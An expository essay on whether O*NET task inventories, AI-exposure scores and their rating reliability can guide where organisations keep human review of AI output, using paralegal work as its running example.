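# Using O*NET-style task inventories to decide where human oversight of AI must stay

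## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Organisations that give work to AI systems have to decide which results a person will still check. Checking everything takes up much of the time that the AI saved, but if nobody checks, the mistakes reach whoever receives the work. Organisations therefore need to make this decision for each task, and few have a good list of their tasks.

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations. It is the best-known task inventory, meaning a standard list of the tasks that make up each occupation, usually with ratings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, count 923 occupations in a recent version and 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task, or about twenty tasks per occupation. Researchers have scored these tasks several times for how much AI could speed them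 up. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, and 16 of them used O*NET data in some way. A manager can therefore look up an occupation and see which tasks AI can probably help with. The question is whether anyone can safely use this information to decide where people can step back and where they must stay to oversee AI.

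Paralegal work is a good test case. A paralegal researches the law, organises case files and drafts documents for a lawyer, who is responsible for the result. Much of this is reading and writing that language models can do quickly, and some possible mistakes, such as citing a case that does not exist, can reach a judge.

### From occupations to tasks

By the early 2000s, economists knew that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, but they did not agree on why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for an explanation by splitting jobs into tasks and asking which ones a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them into code. They argued that computers replace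 people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones. One of their examples of higher productivity was legal research, which improves with comprehensive bibliographic searches.

To test the idea, they took task requirements from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the government catalogue that preceded O*NET, and matched them to samples of American workers from 1960 to 1998. Shifts in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same. The main reason to work with tasks is that the work can change a good deal while the job title stays the same, and anyone who tracks only titles will miss the change.

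"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) analysed jobs as sets of tasks, and that method has held up better than the paper's division of tasks into routine and nonroutine. The paper classed driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine, but machines now do both without anyone having written out the rules. Later researchers still analysed tasks, but classified them by exposure instead of by whether they were routine.

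### What exposure means

The most influential task-level definition of AI exposure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who scored O*NET tasks for exposure to large language models in 2023. They count a task as exposed if access to an AI system would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at equal quality. Researchers apply this definition with an exposure rubric, a set of written rules that people or language models use to sort tasks into classes.

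Exposure marks where AI could plausibly apply. Mouchel and colleagues stress that it does not measure displacement or adoption, or forecast wages. A firm may leave an exposed task wholly to people because connecting the software costs too much, or because it sees no demand for it. An occupation's score is also not the share of the job that AI will take over. The 2023 scores put general paediatricians at 48 percent, which Mouchel and colleagues say may overstate what AI can do at present. Observed usage, meaning evidence from AI service logs that people bring a task to AI, can err in the other direction. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of legal professionals, who rely on specialised services that the logs of a general chatbot do not cover.

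The definition also doesn't specify how the person and the machine divide the work. A paralegal who drafts twice as fast with AI help and an AI system that drafts and sends by itself could both pass the halving test. Putka and colleagues want O*NET to score the two arrangements separately. In augmentation, AI assists people with work they already do, and they stay fully responsible for the decisions. In automation, AI interprets the information, chooses the next step and carries it out, all without human approval.

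Approval is part of both definitions, so calling a task automated in this sense assumes that no person signs off each result. It doesn't rule out other forms of human review. A supervisor can still read through what the system did yesterday, or stand by to shut it off while it runs.

### Forms of human review

In human review, a person checks what an AI system has produced or done, before or after it takes effect, in every case or in a sample. Human oversight is broader and also includes monitoring, the power to stop the system and responsibility for the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe.

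The most familiar form of review is approval before action. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the person who approves a gate, because the process cannot deliver a result without that person. They contrast this with a switch, a person who can redirect or halt a process that otherwise runs by itself. In an office the two can look nearly identical. If a program sends a letter to a client only after a paralegal clicks "approve", the paralegal is a gate. If the program sends the letter after ten minutes unless she objects, she is a switch, and the letter goes out even when she is at lunch.

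A gate is often safer, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that it provides no oversight when people routinely click through it without exercising judgement. Gaube and colleagues worry about a related failure, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The organisation then has an illusion of control, which may well be worse than knowing it has none.

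The simplest form of the switch is monitoring with power to stop, in which a person watches the system work and can interrupt it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses this for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text published by the European Commission covers the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system through a "stop" button or something similar. An amendment of July 2026, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes, postponed many of the high-risk duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* now gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for different groups of systems.

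Checking afterwards is different because the output has already had its effect. Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor read anonymised chat logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. If every student held one conversation a week, that minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations. Students had already read a bad explanation by the time a tutor spotted it, so the feedback could only improve later answers. Even that was slow, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first, and the assistant was updated from it only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference.

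This differs from approval in whether the person can act before the output takes effect, not in how much time passes. Baum and Laux describe decisions that an organisation holds back until someone has reviewed the whole batch. The review may come days later and still prevent every error in the batch. Similarly, a lawyer who reads all of Friday's AI drafts on Monday, before any leave the office, can still correct them in time.

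Sampling determines how many outputs a person reviews, and it can be combined with any of these timings. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement that lets a company called Legion use AI to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, mostly ones people take for years. Human review changes in stages. For the first 250 requests, a physician must review each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and physicians' rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then check the next 1,000 after the fact, with a required agreement rate of 99 percent. After that, only a random sample is reviewed each month. At every stage, some cases go straight to a clinician, including those of patients who show signs of suicidality or mania, are pregnant, or ask for a person.

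Every request is for the same task, which an inventory would list on one line, "Renew a prescription," with one exposure score. But the form of review changes twice between the first request and the last, and it changes again for a pregnant patient.

### Two different claims

The halving definition allows a task to be one that AI can do and also one that a person must check. Suppose a paralegal needs two hours to summarise a set of witness statements. If an AI system drafts the summary in five minutes and she spends forty more checking it against the originals, the job takes 45 minutes. That is less than half the original time, so the task is exposed even with the human check included. The check may also be needed to bring the work up to equal quality.

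The two claims are related. If a careful check took seventy minutes, the job would take 75 minutes and the task would no longer pass the test. A heavy need for checking can therefore lower exposure, and a rater who considers only how fast the AI writes will set the score too high. But this effect depends on how long the check takes, not on how much damage a missed error would do, so it is small when checking is quick. A filing deadline, for example, takes a moment to verify, but a wrong one can lose a case.

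Confusing the claims leads people to misread both high and low scores. A manager who drops the human check because a task scores high has mistaken a statement about time for one about risk. A low score doesn't show that people must stay in charge, either. Delivering papers by hand scores low because the work is physical, and there is no AI output for anyone to review.

Managers seem to treat using AI and having a human review its output as separate decisions. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked each to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. They randomly assigned the managers to read about either standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, or tasks that call for professional judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Every manager then rated, on five-point scales,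 how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone and how important it would be for a human to critically review the AI's output.

Complexity lowered managers' willingness to use AI by 0.54 points. It raised their rating of the importance of human review by only 0.15, in part because that rating was already high. Even for standardised tasks, which they were more willing to hand over to AI, they rated review at 4.32 out of 5. Firms that already used more kinds of AI application rated it slightly higher, though this correlation could have several causes.

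This is decent evidence that managers distinguish between being willing to delegate a task and wanting a check on it. It is much weaker evidence about which tasks need checking. Managers can call review important without committing to do any, Rost and Stephany did not measure what the firms actually check, and the average rating is so close to the top of the scale that it leaves little room for ratings to differ between tasks.

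### Granularity, reliability and validity

Three terms from measurement help in judging whether scores for the first claim can say anything about the second.

Granularity is how finely a list divides the work. An inventory might have a single line for drafting legal documents, which would cover both a cover letter and a sworn statement. Both would then get the same score, and any decision about review based on that score would apply to both. A finer list would separate them but would have more lines to rate and keep up to date. The problem predates AI exposure scores. Autor and colleagues noted that computers may take over the routine components of a mostly nonroutine task.

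Reliability is the degree to which ratings would come out the same with other raters or on another day. If one person scores a task as exposed and another does not, a decision based on either score depends partly on who was asked. Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of individual differences, but it can't correct for a gap in knowledge that all the raters share. Putka and colleagues observe that people who know a job well often know too little about AI to judge its effect on that job, while AI experts tend not to know the job. A panel whose members share such a gap can agree closely and still be wrong.

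Validity is the degree to which a rating supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so a score can be valid for one use and poor for another. A bathroom scale with steady readings measures weight well but is still a bad guide to fitness. Mouchel and colleagues hold that the validity of an exposure index has to be argued rather than assumed. Drawing on measurement theory, they add that the argument has to cover the consequences of using the scores as well as their meaning. Researchers built exposure scores to show where AI could save time, so using them to decide where a person must keep checking AI's work is a new use that needs its own argument.

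## How O*NET's task lists and ratings are made

Every exposure score is a judgement about a written task description, such as whether AI would halve the time the task takes. O*NET staff write the descriptions, and people who know the job confirm that the tasks belong to it. They were describing jobs for career advice and training policy and weren't considering who would check a machine's work, but their methods determine which tasks a manager will find on the list.

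### From a dictionary to a database

The Department of Labor published its first Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1939, mainly to help employment offices match people to vacancies. Government analysts watched people at work and wrote up each job. The last edition, in 1991, covered more than 12,000 occupations. Keeping the dictionary current was slow and expensive. It also divided factory work much more finely than office work, and its format made it hard to see which skills carried over from one occupation to another. In 1993 an advisory panel recommended a database that would describe all occupations with the same set of characteristics, and the department released the first version of O*NET in the late 1990s.

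O*NET has only 923 occupations, so each covers a wider range of jobs than a typical entry in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles did. Federal regulations still cite the dictionary in 23 places, including rules on who qualifies as disabled, according to O*NET's latest request for permission to run its surveys.

### How tasks enter and leave the list

Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget before they survey the public, and O*NET's request for March 2024 to February 2027 describes how its task lists are made and rated. Staff first extract task information from several sources on the internet and turn it into a questionnaire with a definition of the occupation and a list of tasks. People in the occupation mark which tasks are relevant to their work, rate those tasks, and can write in any that are missing. Before the next survey of the same occupation, staff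 revise the list with current information and the relevant write-ins. They also use comments from professional associations on the descriptions.

No step in this procedure requires anyone to watch people work, as the dictionary's analysts did. A new task therefore reaches the list only after someone describes it online or workers write it in. Suppose paralegals now spend part of each morning checking the citations in AI drafts. A manager would want to see this human review in the inventory, but it may be missing for years after it becomes routine.

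O*NET has a separate category of emerging tasks for this kind of change. Release 31.0, published in August 2026, added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations. Some emerging tasks come from a newer method that combines AI with subject experts. O*NET used it for an earlier release, 29.3, to identify tasks involving drones in 55 occupations.

O*NET drops a task from its list when too few people recognise it as part of their job. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, a statement has needed a relevance rating of at least 25 percent since release 29.0, up from 10 percent. The new threshold applied to the 80 occupations with new task ratings in that release and affected 466 statements in another 228 occupations.

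This rule makes sense for a career website, since a student doesn't need to read about work that few people in the occupation do. It is less helpful for deciding on oversight, because a manager who goes through the inventory line by line won't be prompted to think about the tasks it leaves out. For example, if 60 paralegals answer the questionnaire and 12 of them handle money the firm holds for clients, the task drops off the list because only 20 percent do it, even if all 12 consider it the most serious part of their job. (The real calculation is a little more complicated, because O*NET weights the answers of workers it samples through employers.)

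After these additions and removals, O*NET's *Task Statements* gives a total of 18,838 statements for release 31.0. That is 42 more than Mouchel and colleagues counted.

### From single tasks to general activities

Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation. If paralegals and legal secretaries both file documents with a court, O*NET has a separate statement for each occupation, and the two can differ in wording and ratings. To make such work comparable, occupational analysts link the statements to Detailed Work Activities (DWAs), more general descriptions that occupations share.

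O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* lists 24,087 links between task statements and detailed work activities (DWAs) in release 31.0. A statement can have more than one link, and the average is about 1.3. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 DWAs in the previous release, so each DWA covers eleven or twelve task statements on average.

Above this level, the categories form a tree. Each DWA belongs to exactly one of 332 Intermediate Work Activities, and each of those belongs to one Generalized Work Activity, of which O*NET has long had 41. A paralegal's task of gathering statutes and court decisions could fall under an activity such as researching legal materials, which lawyers and judges' clerks also do. At the top level, it would fall under getting information, which also covers much work unrelated to law.

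The hierarchy saves effort because a researcher can score about two thousand activities instead of nearly nineteen thousand tasks. But each activity's score then applies to every task linked to it. A lawyer's research and a paralegal's research would get the same score, even though a second person normally sees the paralegal's results and perhaps nobody else sees the lawyer's.

### What workers rate

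Respondents mark whether each task is relevant to their job. If it is, they rate its importance on a scale from 1 to 5 and choose one of seven categories for how often they do it, from once a year or less to hourly or more. O*NET publishes the percentage of respondents who marked the task relevant, called its relevance rating, along with the mean importance rating and the percentage who chose each frequency category.

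O*NET's *Task Ratings* file contains these ratings for 911 occupations, with fields for the sample size, standard error, 95 percent confidence interval and a warning where precision is low. The file has 165,780 rows, and a fully rated task has nine: one for relevance, one for importance and seven for frequency. That implies about 18,420 rated tasks, or 98 percent of the total.

O*NET uses two of its three ratings, relevance and importance, to classify tasks as core or supplemental. A task is core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance is at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are supplemental, including both common tasks of minor importance and tasks that fewer people do but consider important. For example, a task that 75 percent of paralegals do would be supplemental if they rated its importance at 2.9 on average. A task with a relevance of 60 percent and a mean importance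 of 4.8 would also be supplemental.

A task labeled "supplemental" is therefore not necessarily safe to leave unchecked. The label can mean that only some paralegals do the task, for instance those in one branch of law, and it does not measure the consequences of mistakes.

O*NET's list for paralegals and legal assistants gives an idea of the material. In shortened form, it has included these tasks:

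- preparing legal documents such as briefs, pleadings, appeals, wills and contracts
- gathering and analysing research material such as statutes, court decisions and legal articles
- investigating the facts and law of a case, using public records and internet sources
- preparing affidavits and correspondence, and keeping the files in order
- meeting clients and other professionals to discuss the details of a case
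- filing pleadings with the court clerk

Some of these lines combine several pieces of work. Even for a narrow task, like filing pleadings, the three ratings cover only what share of paralegals do it, how often they do it, and how important they consider it. The ratings leave out most of what a decision about review requires, such as whether a lawyer looks at the filing first, how long a proper check takes, and whether the court would accept a corrected version the next day.

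Importance is the rating people are most likely to mistake for a measure of risk. A paralegal may rate a task 5 because errors in it are disastrous, because it takes up her whole week, or because her boss cares about it. The published mean combines ratings given for all of these reasons. O*NET has an item on the consequence of error, but respondents answer it once for the whole job.

### Who answers which questions

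Tasks are only one part of O*NET, and different people rate different parts. O*NET prefers to get information on work activities, working conditions, required knowledge, and education and training from incumbents, meaning people now working in the occupation. Each incumbent found through an employer gets the occupation's task list, some background questions, and one of three long questionnaires on these subjects, assigned at random. So every respondent rates the tasks, but only about a third answer any one of the long questionnaires.

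Trained occupational analysts rate the abilities and skills that an occupation requires, using updated information from workers in that occupation. O*NET considers abilities too abstract for a worker questionnaire, but either workers or analysts could have rated skills. A 2006 comparison by Tsacoumis and Van Iddekinge found no clear evidence that either group's skill ratings were more valid or accurate, so O*NET chose analysts for practical reasons such as cost.

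An index for human oversight that combines, for example, O*NET's rating of a task's importance with its rating of the critical thinking an occupation needs would mix ratings from different sources. People rate the importance of tasks in their own work, while analysts rate critical thinking by reading about other people's work. The critical thinking rating also applies to the occupation as a whole, so it can't show which tasks need critical thinking.

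### Finding people to ask

O*NET's standard method is to find incumbents through their employers. It draws a random sample of workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, favouring industries where the occupations it wants are common. Staff telephone each workplace and look for a contact person, who lists the employees in up to five occupations. A computer then picks who gets a questionnaire, with a limit of 20 people per workplace and 8 per occupation. The contact person hands out the questionnaires, which come with ten dollars in cash or as a gift card and take about half an hour to fill in, preferably outside working hours.

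O*NET requires the list of target workplaces it samples from to cover at least half of the people in an occupation. It adopted this minimum after a test on 18 occupations, in which cutting coverage from 80 percent or more to 50 percent produced no systematic difference in the estimates. The test is reassuring about averages but provides little evidence about unusual jobs within an occupation.

O*NET's sample over-represents large employers. Workplaces with 250 or more employees make up 0.3 percent of the list O*NET samples from and 19 percent of the sample, according to O*NET, which uses statistical weights to correct for this. But O*NET publishes only one set of estimates per occupation. A paralegal in a two-lawyer family practice may send letters that no one else has read, while one in a bank's legal department may work under two layers of approval. Their answers go into the same average,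 and nobody can separate them afterwards.

O*NET considers an occupation complete once it has at least 15 usable responses to each of the three long questionnaires, though it aims for 20. Everyone also gets the task list, so at least 45 people should have rated the tasks of an occupation surveyed this way. The minimum of 15 is based on older data, in which 15 responses kept nearly all average ratings accurate to within 1 to 1.5 points. That is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but it should be narrower for task ratings because more people provide them.

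### Fewer replies and more experts

Getting these replies has become much harder. O*NET reports the following response rates:

| Group | From the start of each method to 2022 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 68% | 39% |
| Employees at participating workplaces | 63% | 48% |
| Occupation experts | 69% | 59% |

An employee can answer only if the employer agrees to take part, so the overall rate for incumbents is the first two rates multiplied together. It falls from about 43 percent to about 19 percent. For the three years to February 2027, O*NET expected to sample 158,050 workplaces to get answers from 18,188 employees.

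A low response rate doesn't by itself make the ratings wrong. O*NET adjusts its weights for differences in industry, region, workplace size and several other characteristics, but it can't adjust for differences it doesn't observe. If the firms that have reorganised their work around AI are also too busy to take part, the ratings will describe the older way of working, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures.

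O*NET has responded by relying more on occupation experts, whom it finds mostly through professional associations. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had contact with the occupation in the past six months. A lawyer who supervises paralegals but has never been one would not qualify.

O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) describes the survey of employers and their workers as "the primary source" of the database, while the current request describes it as one source among several. Experts have historically supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations, but O*NET estimated that their share could reach 40 percent by February 2027.

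Experts probably know their occupations well, and a supervisor may see better than a beginner where mistakes happen. But using experts changes the ratings in at least two ways. One is that the ratings come from fewer people, since each expert fills in all three long questionnaires as well as the task list, and 20 experts are enough to complete an occupation. Up to 2022, the average was about 27 experts per occupation. A sample record in O*NET's *Task Statements*, dated August 2025, shows 26 respondents for a core task of survey researchers.

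The percentage of respondents who call a task relevant also means something different for incumbents than for experts. In a random sample of incumbents, it estimates what share of people in the occupation do the task. Experts aren't a random sample of the workforce, so O*NET doesn't weight their answers, and some of them train or supervise others. Their percentage is closer to a measure of what share of experts regard the task as part of the occupation. O*NET applies the same 67 percent cutoff to both groups when it separates core tasks from supplemental ones.

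### How old the ratings are

O*NET adds new survey data once a year, for only some occupations. It updated the task ratings of 80 occupations in release 29.0 and lists another 78 for the release after 29.3. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in release 31.0.

A full round of the 911 rated occupations would take more than eleven years at 80 occupations a year, or about four and a half at 205. Either way, a single release contains ratings of very different ages. Release 31.0 includes some answers from 2026 and others from well before that, and any from before late 2022 describe work without ChatGPT.

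Old frequency ratings are perhaps the most misleading for decisions about review. AI can turn a task that a paralegal did once a month into one that the office does fifty times a day, with a person involved in only a few cases. The task description may still be accurate even though there are now far more outputs to check. O*NET dates each statement and rating, so users can at least see which ones are old.

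In June, the Department of Labor asked the public for ideas on modernising O*NET, including ways to make its data more timely and detailed (Federal Register, 2026). O*NET reports that it has already combined AI with expert judgement to produce new data on work styles, such as how much an occupation calls for attention to detail, for 891 occupations. It has also published a plan to expand its description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, partly to prepare for collecting the information with AI assistance.

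The NCDA (2026), an American association of career development professionals, supports using job advertisements and AI classification as additional evidence. It objects to presenting them as equivalent to validated survey and expert data unless they meet clear standards, and asks O*NET to publish the source, date, method, confidence level and limitations of every data element. That seems right, especially when the data will guide decisions about AI. If one language model helps to write the task list and another scores it for exposure, both may well miss the same things, and there would be no answers from workers to reveal the mistake.

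### Counterparts outside the United States

Other countries mostly lack ratings of this kind. The International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, ISCO-08, divides all work into 436 groups and gives each a short list of typical tasks, so that statistical offices can sort jobs consistently. It doesn't rate how many people do a task, how often they do it, or how important it is. Its groups are also broader than O*NET's occupations. For example, paralegals share a group with bailiffs and conveyancing clerks. ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations, is finer, with about 3,000 occupations, each within an ISCO-08 group. It lists essential and optional skills and knowledge for each occupation instead of rated tasks. A European law firm could use either classification to draw up a first list of its work, but it would have to find out for itself which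 tasks its paralegals do and how often.

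## How reliable O*NET's own ratings are

O*NET's ratings are its main advantage over the European classifications, but they can help a firm choose which tasks to review only if other raters would have given similar answers. There is detailed evidence on this for the ratings by O*NET's analysts, but much less for the task ratings.

### Agreement and reliability

Agreement is the degree to which raters give the same number. Reliability, in the narrower sense used in rating statistics, is the degree to which they put things in the same order, with similar distances between them.

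Suppose two paralegals rate the importance of three tasks. One gives 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same task the same rating, but their ratings are perfectly reliable because the order and spacing are identical. In another pair, one paralegal gives 4, 4 and 5, and the other gives 5, 4 and 4. Their ratings never differ by more than a point, but they disagree about which task matters most.

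A law firm that reviews AI output for every task rated above 4 needs raters who agree on the numbers. Two raters who rank the tasks in the same order but score them differently would give the firm different lists of tasks to review. If the firm can review only the most important task, the raters only need to agree on the order.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Ratings vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because raters disagree about them, and the ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the tasks:

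ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance from disagreement)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that none of the variation in ratings comes from disagreement between raters, and an ICC of 0 means that the ratings don't distinguish between tasks. The version in O*NET's reports ignores constant differences between raters, so a rater who is always one point harsher than the others doesn't lower it.

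### What averaging does

Averaging makes ratings more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. In the mean of *k* independent ratings, disagreement contributes only 1/*k* as much variance as in a single rating, while the differences between tasks stay the same size. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, the reliability of the mean follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the mean = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

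If raters have an ICC of 0.2, which is poor, the mean of eight raters has a reliability of 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or 0.67. With 45 raters, it is 9 ÷ 9.8, or 0.92. The table gives more examples, including 20 raters (the number of experts O*NET aims for) and 45 (the minimum number of incumbents who should have rated an occupation's tasks).

| One rater | Mean of 8 | Mean of 20 | Mean of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
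| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A mean can therefore be very reliable even though the individual answers are unreliable. The formula treats all disagreement as noise, whether 45 paralegals answered carelessly or carefully described 45 different jobs.

### Ratings by analysts

The newest figures for abilities come from Burgoyne and Reeder's *O*NET® Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (2025). Eight trained analysts rated 52 abilities, such as written comprehension, for each of 78 occupations, scoring both how important the ability is and what level of it the job requires. The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* covers eight analysts' ratings of 35 skills in 101 occupations from the previous cycle.

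| Median result | Abilities | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the eight ratings | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Reliability within an occupation (importance / level) | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Reliability across occupations (importance / level) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.95 |

Standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.46 show close agreement among eight analysts. The standard deviation is 0.35 when seven analysts choose the same number and the eighth is one point away, and 0.46 when six choose the same number and the other two are one point away.

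Reliability within an occupation shows whether analysts rank abilities in the same order for an occupation such as paralegal. Reliability across occupations, calculated from the last ten cycles, shows whether they rank occupations in the same order on a given ability. The target for both is a median of at least 0.80, which the ratings easily meet.

Importance ratings for selective attention, the ability to concentrate without being distracted, have a reliability across occupations of only 0.17 with one analyst and 0.62 with eight, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For manual dexterity, the figures are 0.83 and 0.97. The typical error in the mean rating is almost the same for both, at 0.13 points for selective attention and 0.14 for manual dexterity. The reliabilities differ because occupations vary less in their ratings for selective attention, with an implied standard deviation of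 about 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for manual dexterity. Nearly every job needs some concentration, so analysts have little basis for ranking occupations on it.

Task ratings may well have the same problem. An occupation's core tasks all have a mean importance between 3 and 5, so their ranking could be unreliable even if the workers who rated them mostly agreed.

The analysts' results probably also overstate how well eight independent observers would agree, because the analysts all read the same material about an occupation and can see its earlier mean ratings when they rate it again. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement dipped slightly in recent cycles because more occupations were new (20 of the 78 in the latest cycle) and had no earlier ratings to consult.

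The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010), a chapter of an expert panel's review of O*NET, raises a deeper objection, which is that analysts may agree because the material they read is so simplified that it leaves out relevant facts about the job. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence about the work than about the summary they all read.

### Ratings of tasks

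None of these figures covers task ratings. The analyst reports cover only abilities and skills, and O*NET's account of how it samples workers and calculates its estimates gives no reliability coefficient for tasks. The National Research Council described the task ratings from an early field test in 80 occupations as promising, but gave no numbers.

Using the 0.98 for abilities to fill this gap would be a mistake, because that figure comes from eight trained people reading the same description of an occupation, while task ratings come from dozens of workers who each have their own job in mind.

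The indirect evidence is mixed. The National Research Council says research suggests that workers rating their own jobs can give sound ratings of concrete things such as tasks, but less reliable ratings of abstract things such as abilities. It adds that researchers still dispute how to interpret agreement between workers. In the 2006 comparison of skill ratings, workers gave higher ratings than analysts and agreed less with one another.

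In O*NET's published figures for 143 occupations surveyed through incumbents, half of the means on five-point scales had a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.5 points or less, and 95 percent had one of plus or minus 1.1 points or less. These figures cover only the 145 five-point scales that all occupations share, so they exclude task ratings. Task means should be more precise because, by the time of the 2010 review, an average of about 100 people had rated an occupation's tasks, compared with 33 for each of the long questionnaires.

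A careful user can go further with the published standard errors of the task ratings. Burgoyne and Reeder calculate the typical error in a mean from its reliability, and the same formula also works in reverse:

reliability ≈ 1 − (standard error ÷ standard deviation of the means)²

Suppose the mean importance ratings of an occupation's tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the typical standard error is 0.15, the reliability of the tasks' order is about 0.86. If it is 0.25, the reliability is only 0.61, and a firm shouldn't rely much on the difference between the fifth task and the tenth. These estimates are approximate and probably a little low, because the published standard errors also reflect people who rate everything harshly, which doesn't change the order.

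No calculation of this kind can detect a bias that most raters share. Burgoyne and Reeder mention a suggestion that some incumbents deliberately inflate their ratings to influence decisions about things like pay and training. Workers who knew that the ratings would decide which tasks go to AI would have at least as much reason to inflate them. O*NET has incumbents rate how serious a mistake would be. The National Research Council considers that question equally open to inflation and asks why it is left to incumbents.

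### Problems with the questions

When O*NET tested its first questionnaires, respondents struggled with the instructions and some of the terms. The questions also didn't specify whether they were about the job's past, present or future. O*NET shortened and simplified the questionnaires, but the National Research Council judged the changes "inadequate to ensure that the surveys are understandable and usable."

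Some items are very vague. In one, workers use a seven-point scale to rate the level of "identifying objects, actions, and events" their job requires. Some points on the scale have examples, called anchors. Testing a car's transmission is the anchor for level 2, and determining how a virus reacts to a new drug is the anchor for level 6. A paralegal has to work out where reading a contract falls between the two.

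In a paper for the panel, Michael Handel argued that the steps between the anchors are unequal and that the level 6 anchors, such as arguing a case before the Supreme Court, are so extreme that they discourage people from using the top of the scale. He also found that the importance and level ratings had an average correlation of 0.92, so the two ratings measured nearly the same thing. He would have replaced many of the scales with specific questions that workers can answer more easily.

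In a study for the Social Security Administration, Gustafson and Rose also found that some anchors, the examples that mark levels on a rating scale, confuse how difficult something is with how much is at stake. The level 6 anchor for written comprehension was understanding an instruction book on repairing missile guidance systems. The book may be easy to read, but the danger of a faulty missile could still push the rating up. Anyone using such a rating to decide where people should check AI's work couldn't tell how much of it reflected difficulty and how much reflected danger.

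Task ratings avoid most of these problems. A statement about filing pleadings is much more concrete than one about identifying events, and the task questionnaire has no level scale and no anchors. But O*NET still doesn't define rating points such as "very important." The National Research Council notes that raters apply their own standards with some consistency, though these may not match those of the people who use the data.

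O*NET has since revised the instructions and the presentation of the anchors in its knowledge and work activities questionnaires, which should make them clearer.

### The case for the ratings

Despite these faults, the ratings contain real information. For example, many of them correlate with wages in sensible ways. In data on about 223,000 American workers, ratings of work with data and of management tasks have an average correlation of 0.37 with pay. The average is 0.27 for work with other people and close to zero for physical work. Confused or careless answers wouldn't produce this pattern, though some results are odd, such as near vision having a higher correlation with pay than programming does.

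O*NET's sampling is another strength, because it reaches far more people in uncommon occupations than a general household survey could. It finds most of them through their employers, whose classification of a job is likely to be more accurate than one based on a worker's own short description. The National Research Council found the sampling design well documented and its steps apparently appropriate, but called for a review of whether a better design was available.

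O*NET also has standing quality controls. At the time of the 2010 review, staff entered answers from paper questionnaires twice to catch typing errors. O*NET also flags any mean analyst rating whose 95 percent confidence interval extends more than about one point either way. In the latest ability cycle, it flagged none of the importance ratings and 0.27 percent of the level ratings.

This is a good defence of O*NET as a description of occupations, but it gives weaker support for using task ratings to decide what people should review. The wage correlations are for the general scales, and a task's effect on pay is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake in that task would do.

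### One occupation, many jobs

O*NET publishes one average per occupation, which in effect treats differences between workers' answers as error. Some of these differences are error and others reflect real differences in the work, but outside researchers can't tell which are which because O*NET doesn't publish the individual answers.

*Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, analysed ratings from 38,041 federal employees in 61 occupations, who judged how important various worker requirements were for their jobs. Agreement fell short of acceptable levels in nearly every case. It was hardly any better among people with longer experience, in simpler occupations or on more abstract items. The thesis concludes that the disagreement most likely reflects real differences, because single job titles cover distinct groups of workers. That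 explanation is plausible, but the thesis reached it by ruling out others and didn't test it directly. The study also looked at worker requirements instead of tasks and didn't use O*NET data.

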